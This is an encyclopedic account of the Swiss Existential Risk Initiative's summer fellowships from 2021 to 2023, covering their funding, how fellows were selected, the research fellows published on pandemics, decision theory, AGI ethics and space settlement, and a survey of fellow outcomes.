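# The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) summer research programme

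## What was CHERI, who started it, and how did its summers work?

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, or CHERI (CH is the country code for Switzerland), was a small project that paid students to spend a summer researching threats to humanity's survival. It ran the programme in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Each participant, or fellow, worked under a mentor, usually an experienced researcher from outside the organisation who advised on one project. In 2024 CHERI renamed itself Pivotal Research and moved its fellowship to London, where it still runs.

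An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of serious worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people and then ended would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. CHERI used the narrower term in its name, the wider one in its statement of purpose, and both interchangeably in its announcements.

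The project grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement are longtermists, who think that protecting the distant future is among the most important things anyone can do now. They therefore care a great deal about preventing extinction and about having enough people who know how to study it.

CHERI was formally a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. Its stated purpose in 2021, which survives on the EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* page, was to draw students, researchers and professors into work that would reduce global catastrophic risks, "by providing skill, knowledge development, and a network". The professors are hard to find in what followed. Apart from its own summers, CHERI was a partner in the 2022 PIBBSS fellowship, a separate programme that brought researchers from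 fields such as evolutionary biology and linguistics into AI safety, according to the call for applications, *What can we learn from biological and social systems about designing beneficial AI systems?*

Naomi Nederlof was responsible for the first summer. She had studied psychology and then culture, organisation and management, and she directed both EA Geneva and EA Switzerland before joining the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups. The Centre's undated staff page, *Naomi Nederlof*, also lists her as executive director of CHERI.

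### The grants of 2021

In spring 2021 Nederlof received $34,064 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a fund within EA Funds that supports work on humanity's long-term prospects. The grant, about 2% of what the fund paid out in that round, was for a six-week research programme on global catastrophic risks for up to ten undergraduate and graduate students in Switzerland. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager at the fund, explained his thinking on the grant in *May 2021* (2021), the fund's payout report.

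Gooen's case rested partly on Geneva itself. EA Geneva had introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to longtermism, though they typically then moved to cities where they could work at longtermist organisations. The group had links to the Simon Institute and to the EA community in Lausanne. Geneva is also one of the UN's two main hubs, and much of the local EA work dealt with the UN system. Gooen offered this more as background than as an argument, but by 2023 CHERI was using it as a selling point.

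The other part was a shortage of places. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, had run a summer programme with similar goals. Gooen thought it was quite good but smaller than ideal. FHI did not run it in 2021. Some of its staff instead helped the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) run a ten-week virtual internship. SERI had limited the internship to Stanford students in its first year, then opened it to applicants worldwide. The internship's organisers wrote in *Summer research internship Stanford Existential Risks* (2021) that junior researchers had few such openings that summer.

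Gooen expected the SERI programme to turn out about as well as FHI's had, and this raised his estimate of the value of one more programme. But a summer programme's success at an established research institute is weak evidence about one that a local community group was organising for the first time.

Gooen had similar doubts, and called the grant fairly safe in some ways and fairly risky in others. EA Geneva had run in-person events without notable problems, and ten students was a manageable number. But nobody had run this programme before, and planning was at an early stage. Some advisers had agreed to take part, but Nederlof needed more, so Gooen used the report to invite suitable readers to get in touch. He later explained that by advisers he chiefly meant mentors for the students. He was least sure about the students. SERI and other centres took applicants from anywhere, and he could not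 tell how many promising people at Swiss universities would remain after others went to more competitive programmes.

He did not expect much from the research itself either. Summer projects like these often did not seem directly useful to him, though they could be a sign of better work later. He hoped to learn from the first summer which students would turn up and what they would produce. If the format worked, groups in other cities with strong EA communities might copy it.

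By July, other summer programmes had run out of room and referred four students to CHERI, which told them that it could take them but might not be able to pay them. The fund then gave EA Switzerland $11,094 for the four, to cover stipends, work hours and retreat costs. Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, gives her reasons in *July 2021*, written with Habryka and colleagues. With FHI's programme cancelled, she thought there might not be enough summer places for students who could turn out to be very strong researchers. She was unsure how good CHERI's programme was, because it was so new, but she thought some students would gain from any reasonably structured setting for research. She also thought it would be bad for the group if only some fellows had a stipend.

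The referrals are slight evidence against Gooen's worry about quality, since another programme had thought well enough of these four to refer them, but this doesn't apply to the ten original places.

If all 14 places were filled, the first grant came to about $3,406 per student and the second to about $2,774. Together, the grants totalled $45,158, or about $3,226 per student. The second grant may have been smaller per student because the first had already met the fixed costs, but the fund did not publish a breakdown of either. The second grant included staff time and a retreat, and the first was only meant to help with stipends, possibly alongside other money, so these figures don't show how much each student was paid.

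### The money for 2022 and 2023

In May 2022 the fund awarded CHERI $134,532 for that summer's stipends, three times as much as the year before. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues, 2023) lists the award in a single line and gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether the first summer had settled any of the earlier doubts.

In 2022, CHERI paid 21 fellows CHF 6,000 each, or CHF 126,000 in total. The organisers valued the franc at about a dollar, so the grant would have covered every stipend and left around $8,500. It came to roughly $6,400 per fellow, about twice the 2021 figure, for a programme only a third longer. Some of the increase reflects only the larger cohort's stipends, not staff costs, so CHERI had either become much more generous or raised less money from other sources than in 2021.

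Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, later funded CHERI's summer fellowship. It lists two grants totalling $286,500, without their dates or individual amounts. *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)* (2024), the foundation Good Ventures' entry for a later award, describes that award as following support from Open Philanthropy in May 2023. CHERI had promised applicants a decision by 28 April that year and the fellowship began on 3 July, so the May grant was very probably for the summer of 2023. The date of the other grant is uncertain, but it was most likely also for 2023, because the LTFF had already covered the stipends for 2022.

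On that reading, the known grants for the three summers total about $466,000, of which Open Philanthropy gave about 61%. Its support was not entirely independent of the LTFF's, since Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the fund. However, she warned readers not to take a grant from one as a sign of the other's approval.

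### Three summers compared

The organisers announced the 2024 programme under its new name in *Announcing the Pivotal Research Fellowship* (2024) and counted it as their fourth, which fits one fellowship a year from 2021 to 2023. The details for 2021 come mostly from the LTFF and describe a plan. The details for 2022 come from the organisers, who supplied them for a comparison with two similar programmes, and some of these also reflect plans at the start of the summer. The details for 2023 come from CHERI's call for applications.

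| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 weeks | 8 weeks (4 July to 28 August) | 8 weeks (3 July to 27 August) |
| Place | Not known | Mostly remote, with at least a week and a weekend in person | In person, in Geneva |
| Stipend | Not known | CHF 6,000 (about $6,000) | $5,500 |
| Other support | Retreat | Travel and accommodation for the in-person event | Free accommodation, help with travel costs |
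| Applicants | Not known | About 80 | Not known |
| Participants | Funding for up to 14 | 21 | Not known |
| Eligibility | Students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad; later, apparently, students elsewhere in Europe | Not known | Students at any level and in any subject, and graduates of the past year |

The 2022 fellows met for the first week, from 4 to 8 July, and again for the closing weekend. In between they could join two optional "coworkathons", and a small group arranged to stay together in person. The LTFF called the programme a "summer residence", although most fellows spent it at home.

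In 2023 all fellows spent the full eight weeks in Geneva. The stipend fell slightly, but fellows received free housing, which was worth far more than the difference in such an expensive city. They had desks in a shared office at a policy hub and access to the UN library, and researchers from around Europe gave talks and workshops. CHERI said it particularly wanted people with questions about governance, meaning how institutions might reduce catastrophic risks, because of its connections to policy organisations in the city, but it also expected to take several fellows with more technical questions.

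Eligibility had widened considerably by then. The 2021 rules admitted students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad, including anyone starting or finishing a degree that year. CHERI seems to have relaxed these rules within months and considered candidates from elsewhere in Europe, including the United Kingdom. Gooen's impression was that this happened because worldwide demand was higher than anyone had expected. The 2023 call had no condition about nationality or place of study. Applicants had to be students or have graduated within the past year, and be free to work full time in Geneva through July and August. CHERI offered help with short-stay Schengen visas, so it evidently expected some applicants from outside Europe.

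### Getting in and finding a mentor

Of the three summers, 2022 has the fullest account of how CHERI chose its fellows. It is also the year in which CHERI can be compared with SERI and with the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which ran a similar summer programme.

| 2022 | CHERI | SERI | CERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | About 80 | About 325 | About 650 |
| Participants | 21 | 33 | 24 |
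| Applicants per place | About 4 | About 10 | About 27 |
| Length | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Stipend | CHF 6,000 (about $6,000) | $7,500 | £5,600 (about $7,060) |
| Form | Mostly remote | About a third in person, the rest remote | In person, in Cambridge |

Narrower advertising may help explain why CHERI received fewer applications than SERI and CERI. Both of those programmes advertised on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and CERI spent about £500 on LinkedIn and Facebook advertising. CHERI relied on EA groups on Slack, personal messages, a SERI conference and the newsletters of Swiss universities. Pay does not explain the gap, since CHERI paid about $750 a week, the same as SERI and slightly more than CERI, although CERI's fellows also received food and lodging in a Cambridge college.

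Most applicants who were new to the field came through the newsletters, and CHERI chose some fellows partly because they were new to it. Nederlof reasoned that a student already committed to existential risk would probably find a place in a similar programme anyway, whereas a newcomer might not, so CHERI could make more difference by taking the newcomer. She regarded such applicants as high-risk and high-reward. The ratio of applicants to places is a poor guide to the quality of the cohort, because CHERI was not simply looking for the people SERI or CERI would have wanted. The ratio does mean that CHERI had far fewer people to choose from, as Gooen had feared in 2021.

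Selection in 2022 had two rounds. In the first, applicants sent in either a one-page research project or five questions they might want to research. Those who passed the first round had an interview and filled in a survey, which included a short essay and was designed to test the quality of their reasoning.

In the first round, CHERI asked applicants for either a worked-out project or five questions. SERI asked for short written answers and no project proposal, while CERI asked for a long essay that took about two hours and that two people marked without knowing who had written it. CHERI's approach rewarded applicants who could already frame a research question, which is hard for a student new to the subject. The five-question option may have made it easier for newcomers, though the organisers did not give that as their reason.

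For 2023 CHERI replaced this with a few short tasks that took an hour to an hour and a half, followed by a 20-minute interview. Applications closed on 16 April and final decisions were due on 28 April. CHERI told hesitant candidates to apply because, in its experience, many excellent ones held back.

After choosing its 2022 fellows, CHERI's team paired each of them with a mentor. It started from the student's preferences and looked for a suitable researcher in its own network, which a year earlier had still been short of mentors for ten students. At SERI and CERI, managers who each covered one subject area, such as AI or biological risks, did the matching. CERI's managers finished before the programme began and tailored each match to the fellow's project and long-term needs, while practice at SERI varied a lot between participants.

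## What did the students research and publish?

Seven EA Forum posts certainly came out of CHERI's summer programme. Three 2021 fellows wrote four of them, two 2022 fellows wrote the other three, and each author credits the programme in the text. The forum's *Pivotal Research* page lists more posts, but it mixes research with announcements and later work, so being listed there does not prove that a post began as a summer project.

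| Fellow | Summer | Subject | Mentor thanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rémi T | 2021 | What economists could do about pandemics | Florian Habermacher |
| Rémi T | 2021 | A way of drawing catastrophic risks | Florian Habermacher |
| Benedikt Schmidt | 2021 | Choosing a cause when the probabilities are unknown | None |
| Eleos Arete Citrini | 2021 | Ethical questions about giving values to AI | François Jaquet |
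| Yannick Muehlhaeuser | 2022 | Dangers of badly governed expansion into space | Joseph Levin |
| Yannick Muehlhaeuser | 2022 | A long pause for moral reflection | Joseph Levin |
| Christopher Lankhof | 2022 | Whether settling space would make extinction less likely | None |

Only Citrini's post is mainly about AI, and it is a work of philosophy. Nobody in the group ran an experiment. The fellows mostly read, sorted arguments and built simple models, which is about as much as they could do in six or eight weeks.

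### Pandemics and the shape of a risk

Rémi T, an economics student, asked whether economists should work on preventing and preparing for pandemics. The co-author, Siméon, was in SERI's programme that summer, and each wrote about half of the list of research questions. They judged the field by how large the problem is, how few people work on it, and how much additional work would help. These three tests come from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives advice on careers that do good. Rémi T and Siméon thanked a second mentor, David Manheim.

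To estimate the size of the problem, they relied on the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of a pandemic permanently ending civilisation within a century at 1 in 30. To see how crowded the field was, they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for economics papers about disease. Covid had led to a large number of these, but only about one in three of the recent ones looked at all relevant to preparing for another pandemic, and very few mentioned future pandemics in their abstracts. The pair first guessed that 10 to 50 economists would be working on preparedness five years later, then raised this to about 100. The higher figure makes the field less neglected, but it also eases their worry that a newcomer would struggle to find supervisors, funding and jobs.

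Their evidence that economists would be useful was mostly an analogy with climate change, another global problem that natural scientists understand best but that economists have helped shape policy on. They concluded that most economics students should seriously consider the field. They also warned that they were early in their careers, knew little about how pandemics work and had probably got some things wrong.

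The list of research questions may be the more useful half. It includes how the benefits of dual-use research, meaning science that others could turn to harm, compare with its risks, whether trade data could predict where an outbreak would spread first, and how vaccine makers could prepare for demand at least ten times the normal level. Another proposed topic was insurance that would release money while an outbreak is still small. Governments could not spend that money on anything else, so they would have less reason to wait.

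Rémi T's other post, published within an hour of the first, proposed drawing each risk as a rectangle. The width is the risk's probability, the height is how bad it would be, and the area is the expected badness. A risk such as a pandemic gets two rectangles, one for the outcomes that civilisation survives and one for those it does not. The second, existential rectangle has extra height to account for the loss of everything that might have come afterwards.

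Preventing a catastrophe makes its rectangle narrower. Limiting the damage makes it lower, but that doesn't work on the existential rectangle, because nobody can make the end of civilisation much less bad. People could instead make some of those outcomes survivable by containing an outbreak before it grows too large, or by storing seeds in a vault, as Norway does on Svalbard, so that survivors could grow crops again. The existential rectangle then narrows and the other one widens a little. The newly survivable disasters are also the worst of the survivable kind, so they raise that rectangle's average height.

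Rémi T used the drawings to argue against fixating on the most frightening scenario. Engineered pandemics look worse than natural ones, but if two measures reduce the engineered risk equally, the one that also reduces the natural risk is better.

A commenter objected that a single event can turn out in many ways, so it should be drawn as a curve. The commenter imagined a pandemic with a 10% chance of happening. If it happened, it would have a 20% chance of killing 1 million people, a 10% chance of killing 5 million, a 1% chance of killing 100 million and a 0.1% chance of killing about 7 billion. That works out at 870,000 expected deaths, of which 700,000 come from the last outcome, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. Rémi T's pair of rectangles would show this, though a single rectangle would hide it, so the objection is weaker than it seems, at least for a reader who mainly wants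 to separate extinction from everything else. Rémi T agreed about the curve and had already listed it as an open question. The commenter also pointed out that two disasters might together end civilisation when neither would alone, and Rémi T did not know how to draw that.

### A choice without known probabilities

The width of each rectangle is a probability, and for many existential risks nobody has a reliable one. Benedikt Schmidt studied how this affects a person deciding where to put their efforts.

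Economists call a situation ambiguous when the probabilities themselves are unknown. In a classic example, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and another holds an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they are betting on, and this preference is ambiguity aversion. Schmidt used an existing model of it, in which the decision maker considers a range of possible probabilities and works out the expected value of an option under each. The option's score is then

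score = α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value)

where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures pessimism. At α = 1 only the worst case counts.

Schmidt, following an unpublished paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, imagined an altruist choosing between reducing existential risk and a nearer-term project, such as helping people alive today. Work on existential risk may fail to matter either because it is unnecessary, as humanity would have survived anyway, or because it is insufficient, as the catastrophe happens regardless. Schmidt assigned illustrative values of 1 to the nearer-term project and 100 to a good future, and considered the two kinds of failure separately.

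| | Value if the existential risk work would make the difference | Value if it would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is sufficient, perhaps unnecessary** | | |
| Nearer project | 1 | 101 |
| Existential risk work | 100 | 100 |
| **Work is necessary, perhaps insufficient** | | |
| Nearer project | 1 | 1 |
| Existential risk work | 100 | 0 |

If existential risk work is sure to be sufficient, it guarantees a value of 100, while the nearer project is a gamble between 1 and 101, so an ambiguity-averse person chooses the existential risk work. If the work is necessary but might not be enough, the nearer project has the guaranteed value, and the same person chooses that instead.

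Someone who is neutral about ambiguity would not switch. With a single known probability, the existential risk work is the better choice in both cases as long as its chance of making the difference is above 1%. Suppose instead that the chance is known only to lie between 0.1% and 5%, and that α is 0.9. In the first case, the nearer project scores 96.49 and the existential risk work a certain 100. In the second, the existential risk work scores 0.59 and the nearer project a certain 1. The altruist therefore chooses the existential risk work in the first case and the nearer project in the second, although the range of probabilities is the same.

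Schmidt's wording is a little too strong. In the second case, an averse person "will opt for" the nearer project only if some of the probabilities they take seriously are below 1%. If the range were 2% to 5%, the existential risk work would score 2 even at the lowest probability.

Schmidt then combined the cases, using letters for the values: w for a good future plus the nearer project (101 in the example), x for a good future alone (100), y for the nearer project alone (1) and z for neither (0). The general result depends on the ratio between what the nearer project adds and what a good future adds, here 1 to 100. A commenter could not see why the order w > x > y > z should imply that w − x equals y − z. The order alone doesn't imply this, since 10, 5, 2 and 1 are in the right order but 10 − 5 does not equal 2 − 1. Schmidt replied that the definitions of the four values mattered too. The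 model relies on the benefits of the two projects adding up, so that helping someone today is worth the same whether or not humanity later dies out.

Schmidt thought the second case was closer to reality, since nobody can be sure that an effort will be enough, and concluded that ambiguity aversion tends to push people away from existential risk work. This is the weakest step in the argument, because "necessary" in the model means that catastrophe is certain unless this person helps, and hardly anyone believes that about their own career. In most real decisions, the work might be unnecessary and might also be insufficient, and whether ambiguity aversion favours it then depends on the actual ranges of probabilities.

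### Values for a machine

Eleos Arete Citrini wrote a research agenda on the ethics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can solve problems in roughly the same range of subjects as humans. Value alignment is the task of making such a system share human values. Citrini asked how far this task depends on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what morality is and whether there are moral truths. The post summarises a longer text on Citrini's blog, which ends with lists of further questions.

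Citrini argued that developers should not reject the orthogonality thesis, which denies that greater intelligence brings better goals. If the thesis is true, an AGI might work out what is right and have no motivation to do it. Citrini argued that developers could safely reject the thesis only if they were extremely confident that recognising a moral truth is enough to motivate any mind, and that nobody should be so confident. The argument depends only on there being a fair chance that the thesis is true, because wrongly assuming that a clever machine will be good could do enormous harm.

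In Citrini's view, the makers of the first AGI might lock in a mistake if they permanently fixed their own values in it. Citrini also rejected deliberately leaving an AGI unaligned out of respect for other kinds of mind, because it might take over and show no such respect itself. Citrini preferred to start with the best values people now have and leave room for the system to improve on them. The agenda does not explain how to build such a system, or who would judge whether a change was an improvement.

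Another part is about whether an AGI could be a moral agent (a being with duties) without being a moral patient (a being to whom others owe something). No such being is known today. Citrini suspected that real moral deliberation might require the ability to feel, in which case an AGI without that ability could never be a full moral agent.

Citrini started the summer with only a few dozen hours of background in metaethics and about as little in AGI, and valued the weekly video calls with Jaquet. This is the clearest evidence in the posts of a mentor helping a newcomer with an unfamiliar subject.

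### Space and the far future

Both fellows of 2022 wrote about expansion into space. Yannick Muehlhaeuser collected reasons to fear it in *Risks from Bad Space Governance* (2023). Some of these risks could arise fairly soon. A country that is weaker on Earth could gain a military advantage by investing in satellites, and technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. Because space is so hostile to humans, settlers would rely heavily on AI, which governments would find harder to regulate there. He considered the exhaustion of nearby resources, such as ice at the Moon's poles, much less important than the other risks.

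Muehlhaeuser's longer-term worries included a single power that controls all of space, permanent war between distant settlements, and suffering on a vast scale among animals or digital minds. He also feared irreversible steps, such as launching a self-replicating probe that could use the material of one star system to build more probes and send them on to the next. The post is best read as an overview of a young field. He did not estimate how likely any of these outcomes was, and he expected that others might replace his categories.

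His other post discusses one proposed remedy, the Long Reflection, an idea of the philosopher William MacAskill. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then put off irreversible decisions while it worked out what it valued and what to do with its future. Muehlhaeuser calculated that the annual risk of extinction would have to fall to 10<sup>−17</sup> to keep the total risk at 0.1% until the last stars burn out, in about 10<sup>14</sup> years. He thought it more realistic to aim for a risk that keeps falling over time.

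The case for waiting is that people have often been wrong about morality, and that nobody on Earth could influence settlers once they were far enough away. But a single group that left early could defeat the plan, so somebody would have to stop it. Muehlhaeuser saw a paradox in this, because a world government strong enough to keep every option open might itself become permanent. Delay would also waste energy and matter that people could have used. He judged that not reflecting was more dangerous than reflecting, though he did not estimate either danger. He also doubted that humanity would ever manage the necessary cooperation.

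He suggested that, as well as setting a time limit, people could measure how much new arguments were still changing their minds, and stop when they no longer did. A later *Long Reflection Reading List* recommends only this section of the post. One commenter argued that a society that restrained competition and material progress might become worse at finding the truth. Muehlhaeuser shared the worry and explained that his draft had been unpublished for almost a year.

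Christopher Lankhof was more hopeful about leaving Earth. In *Security Among The Stars* (2023), which introduces a longer essay, he examined how each commonly accepted existential risk would change if people also lived elsewhere. A supervolcano would no longer threaten everyone, but a rogue AI still could. He then considered how a disaster might spread between settlements. A colony that depends on supplies from Earth could die out after a catastrophe there, even if the catastrophe never reached it. Making colonies self-sufficient would protect them but cost more, so security conflicts with profit. He also expected indirect benefits, such as new technology and a stronger sense of common humanity, which are much harder to test.

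A commenter, Ryan, suggested that very good shelters on Earth would be far cheaper than space colonies and provide most of the same protection. He also thought self-sustaining colonies were unlikely within 60 years unless some other technology, such as advanced AI, transformed the world first. Lankhof agreed that shelters were worth building, but replied that they attract much less enthusiasm than settling space, which several groups are already trying to do. Another reader added that people in a shelter could break their isolation through carelessness, which colonists on another planet could not do.

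Lankhof's reply does not show that colonies are better value than shelters, but his main recommendation may not depend on that. He expected people to settle space out of curiosity, rivalry and the hope of profit, and he wanted those who worry about extinction to influence how they did it. Ryan's doubts about timing are the more serious problem, since influence over colonies matters less if they are many decades away.

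### How much work can be found?

Two more posts on the Forum's list may have come from these summers. Tao published a long list of ways to improve institutional decision-making in November 2022. The date fits that year's programme, but the post's link with CHERI is unconfirmed. In June 2024 a user called t6aguirre posted about how alliances, acquisitions and competition law were shaping the AI industry. According to Pivotal Research, the 2024 fellowship began on 1 July, so the post could have come from the 2023 programme, or from neither year's.

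No output can be firmly assigned to 2023, so it is unclear whether that summer's work followed CHERI's preference for governance questions. No known journal article, preprint or thesis from the three summers credits the programme.

For 2021 the count is three of at most 14 fellows, or at least 21%, because CHERI may not have filled every place. For 2022 it is two of 21, or about 10%. Including Tao would make it three, or 14%. The two years together, without Tao, come to five of at most 35, about one in seven. The size of the 2023 group is unknown, so the share for all three years can't be calculated.

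These shares are a minimum for published work and an even poorer measure of how much research the fellows did. A post reaches the Forum's list only if someone tags it, and a fellow who published elsewhere or left out the acknowledgement would be very hard to find. Publication could also be slow. The 2021 posts all appeared by mid-September of that year, but Muehlhaeuser's came out almost 11 months after his summer ended and Lankhof's more than 14. Other fellows may have drafts that they never released. Muehlhaeuser has two publications, but the count leaves out a research agenda for another organisation, the Space Futures Initiative, that took up much of his summer. He also gave up a planned series of posts.

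## What did the fellows gain from it?

Most CHERI fellows left no known publication, but many of the 2022 group answered questions about how the summer had affected them. Fellows of SERI, CHERI and CERI, the three largest existential risk initiatives, filled in the same questionnaires for the Joint ERI Survey (JERIS). The idea came from a conversation between Nederlof and L Rudolf L at a London conference that year. L Rudolf L published the results in September 2022, and disclosed having helped to design CERI's application process, but not to run its summer programme day to day.

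### Who answered

Fellows received three questionnaires, at the start, middle and end of the summer. Many skipped at least one of them.

| | Fellows | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in the three programmes | 78 | 100% |
| Answered at least one questionnaire | 68 | 87% |
| Answered the last one | 50 | 64% |
| Answered the last one, with a link to the middle one | 29 | 37% |
| Answered the last one, with a link to the first | 25 | 32% |
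| Answered all three | 20 | 26% |

Linking each fellow's answers across the questionnaires was a weak point. To stay anonymous, fellows made up a code from personal details and had to reproduce it each time. Some could not, and two pairs of fellows made identical codes, so the survey lost four sets of answers. Only the last questionnaire asked which programme a person belonged to, so if someone dropped out before the end, nobody could tell whether their earlier answers came from a CHERI fellow.

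The results describe five CHERI fellows whose views changed a lot, so at least five of the 25 people who answered at both the start and the end were from CHERI. If CHERI's 21 fellows responded at the same rate as everyone else, about 13 answered the last questionnaire and about seven are in the before-and-after comparison. One or two unusual people could easily move an average based on seven. People who kept filling in forms may also have been happier with the programme than those who stopped.

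### Commitment to the field

For the main question about careers, fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average across the programmes was about 0.8 at the start and did not measurably rise. L Rudolf L suggested that it had little room to rise.

CHERI's fellows started much lower than the others, by about one standard deviation, and their answers changed more. Four of them gave a much lower probability at the end than at the start, and another had the largest increase in the survey. Their lower starting points may partly explain the larger changes, because someone who starts at 0.5 can move far in either direction, while someone who starts at 0.95 can hardly go up.

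The four falls are not necessarily failures. A student who finds out in only eight weeks that this work doesn't suit them has learned something useful, and CHERI told applicants the following year that they could use the fellowship to test their fit for research. But the falls are unwelcome to a funder who hoped the summer would bring more people into the field.

L Rudolf L suggested several reasons for CHERI's lower starting point, all connected with its much smaller number of applicants. A programme might need a large pool to find committed people, even if it advertises in the right places. CHERI might also have been in touch with less committed parts of the EA movement, or SERI and CERI might have given more weight to commitment when choosing fellows. Naomi Nederlof replied that the small pool and CHERI's deliberate choice of some newcomers could both be part of the explanation.

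Both explanations can be true, and Nederlof's has the advantage of coming from someone who knew how CHERI had made its choices. It also helps explain the larger changes, since newcomers presumably have less settled plans. Results from a University of Chicago fellowship that summer, which used its own questionnaire, fit this. About two thirds of its fellows were new to EA or existential risk, and its organiser saw a dramatic increase in how important the newcomers thought the work was. Many wrote at the end, but not at the start, that they intended to do such work. At CHERI, though, more of the big changes were downwards. The published results do not separate its newcomers from its other fellows, so possibly none of the four whose commitment fell were newcomers.

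### Would they have got there anyway?

Nederlof justified choosing newcomers by their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. If a fellow arrives with a 0.8 chance of a career in the field, leaves with the same chance, and would have had it without the programme, the programme has added nothing to that chance, however good the career turns out to be. If a newcomer's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and would otherwise have stayed at 0.2, the programme has added 0.2, even though the newcomer will probably end up doing something else.

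Even that is too generous if the newcomer takes a job that someone equally good would have filled. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that a placement enlarges the field only if the person would not otherwise have got there and the employer would not otherwise have found anyone as good. Fellows can give a rough answer about the first condition, but only employers can say much about the second.

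The first JERIS questionnaire asked fellows what they would have done if their programme had rejected them. The most common answers were an internship unrelated to EA or existential risk, independent research or study, nothing related to a career, and an EA job outside existential risk. Another fellowship like CHERI was not among the most common answers. This is some evidence against Nederlof's premise that committed applicants would probably find a similar place elsewhere, since most fellows in the survey were committed and few seem to have expected one. It also makes the three programmes look more useful, at least for that summer. The answers don't show whether a summer at an ordinary internship would have changed anyone's later career.

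Data from a later period modestly support Nederlof's premise. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay looked at more than 600 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships and found that over 10% did another fellowship afterwards. So some people who get one place can get a second, though the data don't show what they would have done without the first.

### Did they learn to do research?

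At the end of the summer, fellows rated how much the programme had developed their research skills from 1 to 10, where 5 meant as much as they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. The average was 5.7. That is a respectable result for three young programmes if the fellows' expectations of academic internships were accurate, but some fellows may never have done one.

At the start and end of the programme, fellows also rated how comfortable they would feel taking on a research project of a year or more, such as a research master's degree or a PhD. The average hardly changed. Many fellows became slightly more comfortable, but a few became much less so, which L Rudolf L thought might be a sign of discouragement or burnout.

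A commenter was puzzled that fellows counted learning to do research among the most valuable parts of the summer but felt no more ready to do it afterwards. Many were already very comfortable with research at the start, which could explain some of this. L Rudolf L suggested that fellows might also have become better at research while discovering how hard it is, or that they might not have improved much and preferred to think they had.

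Both problems have names in research on medical students. *Communication skills training and the conceptual structure of empathy among medical students*, a study at three Japanese universities, describes a response shift, in which people rate themselves lower after training because they now see how much they have left to learn. It also describes a tendency to report improvement because people assume they must have learned something. Schiekirka, Anders and Raupach (2014), in *Assessment of two different types of bias*, add effort justification, in which people who have worked hard at something overrate what they got out of it.

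A response shift would lower the second JERIS comfort rating, while effort justification would raise the single JERIS rating of skills gained. Fellows may therefore have learned more than the flat comfort ratings suggest, but less than the 5.7 rating for skills gained suggests.

The answers to a third question suggest the same. Fellows rated their comfort with entrepreneurial projects, such as founding a charity or running a large event, and in all three programmes this rose more than comfort with research did. L Rudolf L had included the question as a control and wondered whether young people become more confident about everything as they gain experience. But the fellows had just spent a summer finding out how hard research is, and most had not tried to found anything. They also started less comfortable with entrepreneurship, so their ratings had more room to rise.

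The commenter and L Rudolf L agreed that a better test would be to ask the mentors. In 2023 the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which had grown out of CERI, again relied on fellows' own ratings. Fellows rated their gain in knowledge 8.4 out of 10 and their gain in research skills 7.1, and many wanted more training in the methods their projects needed. These scores can't be compared with the 5.7 because they don't use an academic internship as a reference point. They suggest that a summer of talks and reading groups teaches people about existential risk more easily than it teaches them how to research it. Some CHERI participants joined ERA's later sessions that year.

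### Mentors and project ideas

Nearly all the fellows found their mentor pleasant, but their ratings of how useful the mentors were fell into two clusters, one high and one lower. L Rudolf L suspected that this was partly due to the wording of the scale. The lowest rating, 1, was labelled "not very useful" when it should have had a harsher label, so a fellow with a mildly disappointing mentor might have picked it.

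CHERI fellows rated their mentors slightly lower on average for both usefulness and friendliness than SERI and CERI fellows did, and their ratings varied widely. SERI and CERI fellows were also more likely to give their mentor full marks for both. This might be because SERI and CERI used subject specialists to match fellows with mentors, but so few CHERI fellows responded that two or three bad matches would be enough to explain the gap.

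In the middle questionnaire, fellows divided the credit for their project idea between themselves, their mentor and anyone else. Almost every SERI fellow claimed less than half the credit, while most CERI fellows claimed more than half. A minority of fellows got most of their idea from someone other than their mentor. L Rudolf L did not describe a pattern for CHERI, although its applicants had to bring a project or a list of questions. Nobody tested whether fellows did better work on their own ideas.

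Most fellows worked alone, and many thought a team would have made them more productive or the summer more fun. None of the few who worked in a team would have preferred to work alone. L Rudolf L concluded that programmes should have more teams. This seems worth trying, though people who choose to work together are likely to enjoy it more than people whom an organiser assigns to a team.

All but two of the fellows were happy with their pay. CHERI had greatly increased its planned stipend to match SERI and CERI, which probably explains some of the jump in its funding that year. Three CHERI fellows estimated that they had each lost between 30 and 100 hours to problems caused by the programme, or roughly 9% to 31% of eight full-time weeks. All three otherwise seemed to enjoy the summer, as did a CERI fellow who reported losing 200 hours. L Rudolf L thought some people might have misread the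 question and counted every hour they could have saved under perfect conditions.

The share of women among respondents ranged from 14% at SERI to 30% at CERI. The women enjoyed the summer and felt part of the group as much as the men did.

### The value of meeting in person

Networking, learning to do research and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs were among the things fellows valued most. How much networking they did depended heavily on whether they had met each other.

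| At the end of the summer | Fully remote | Partly or fully in person |
|---|---|---|
| Other fellows they could ask for a career favour | 4 | About 10 |
| Other fellows they expected to stay in touch with | 2 | About 5 |

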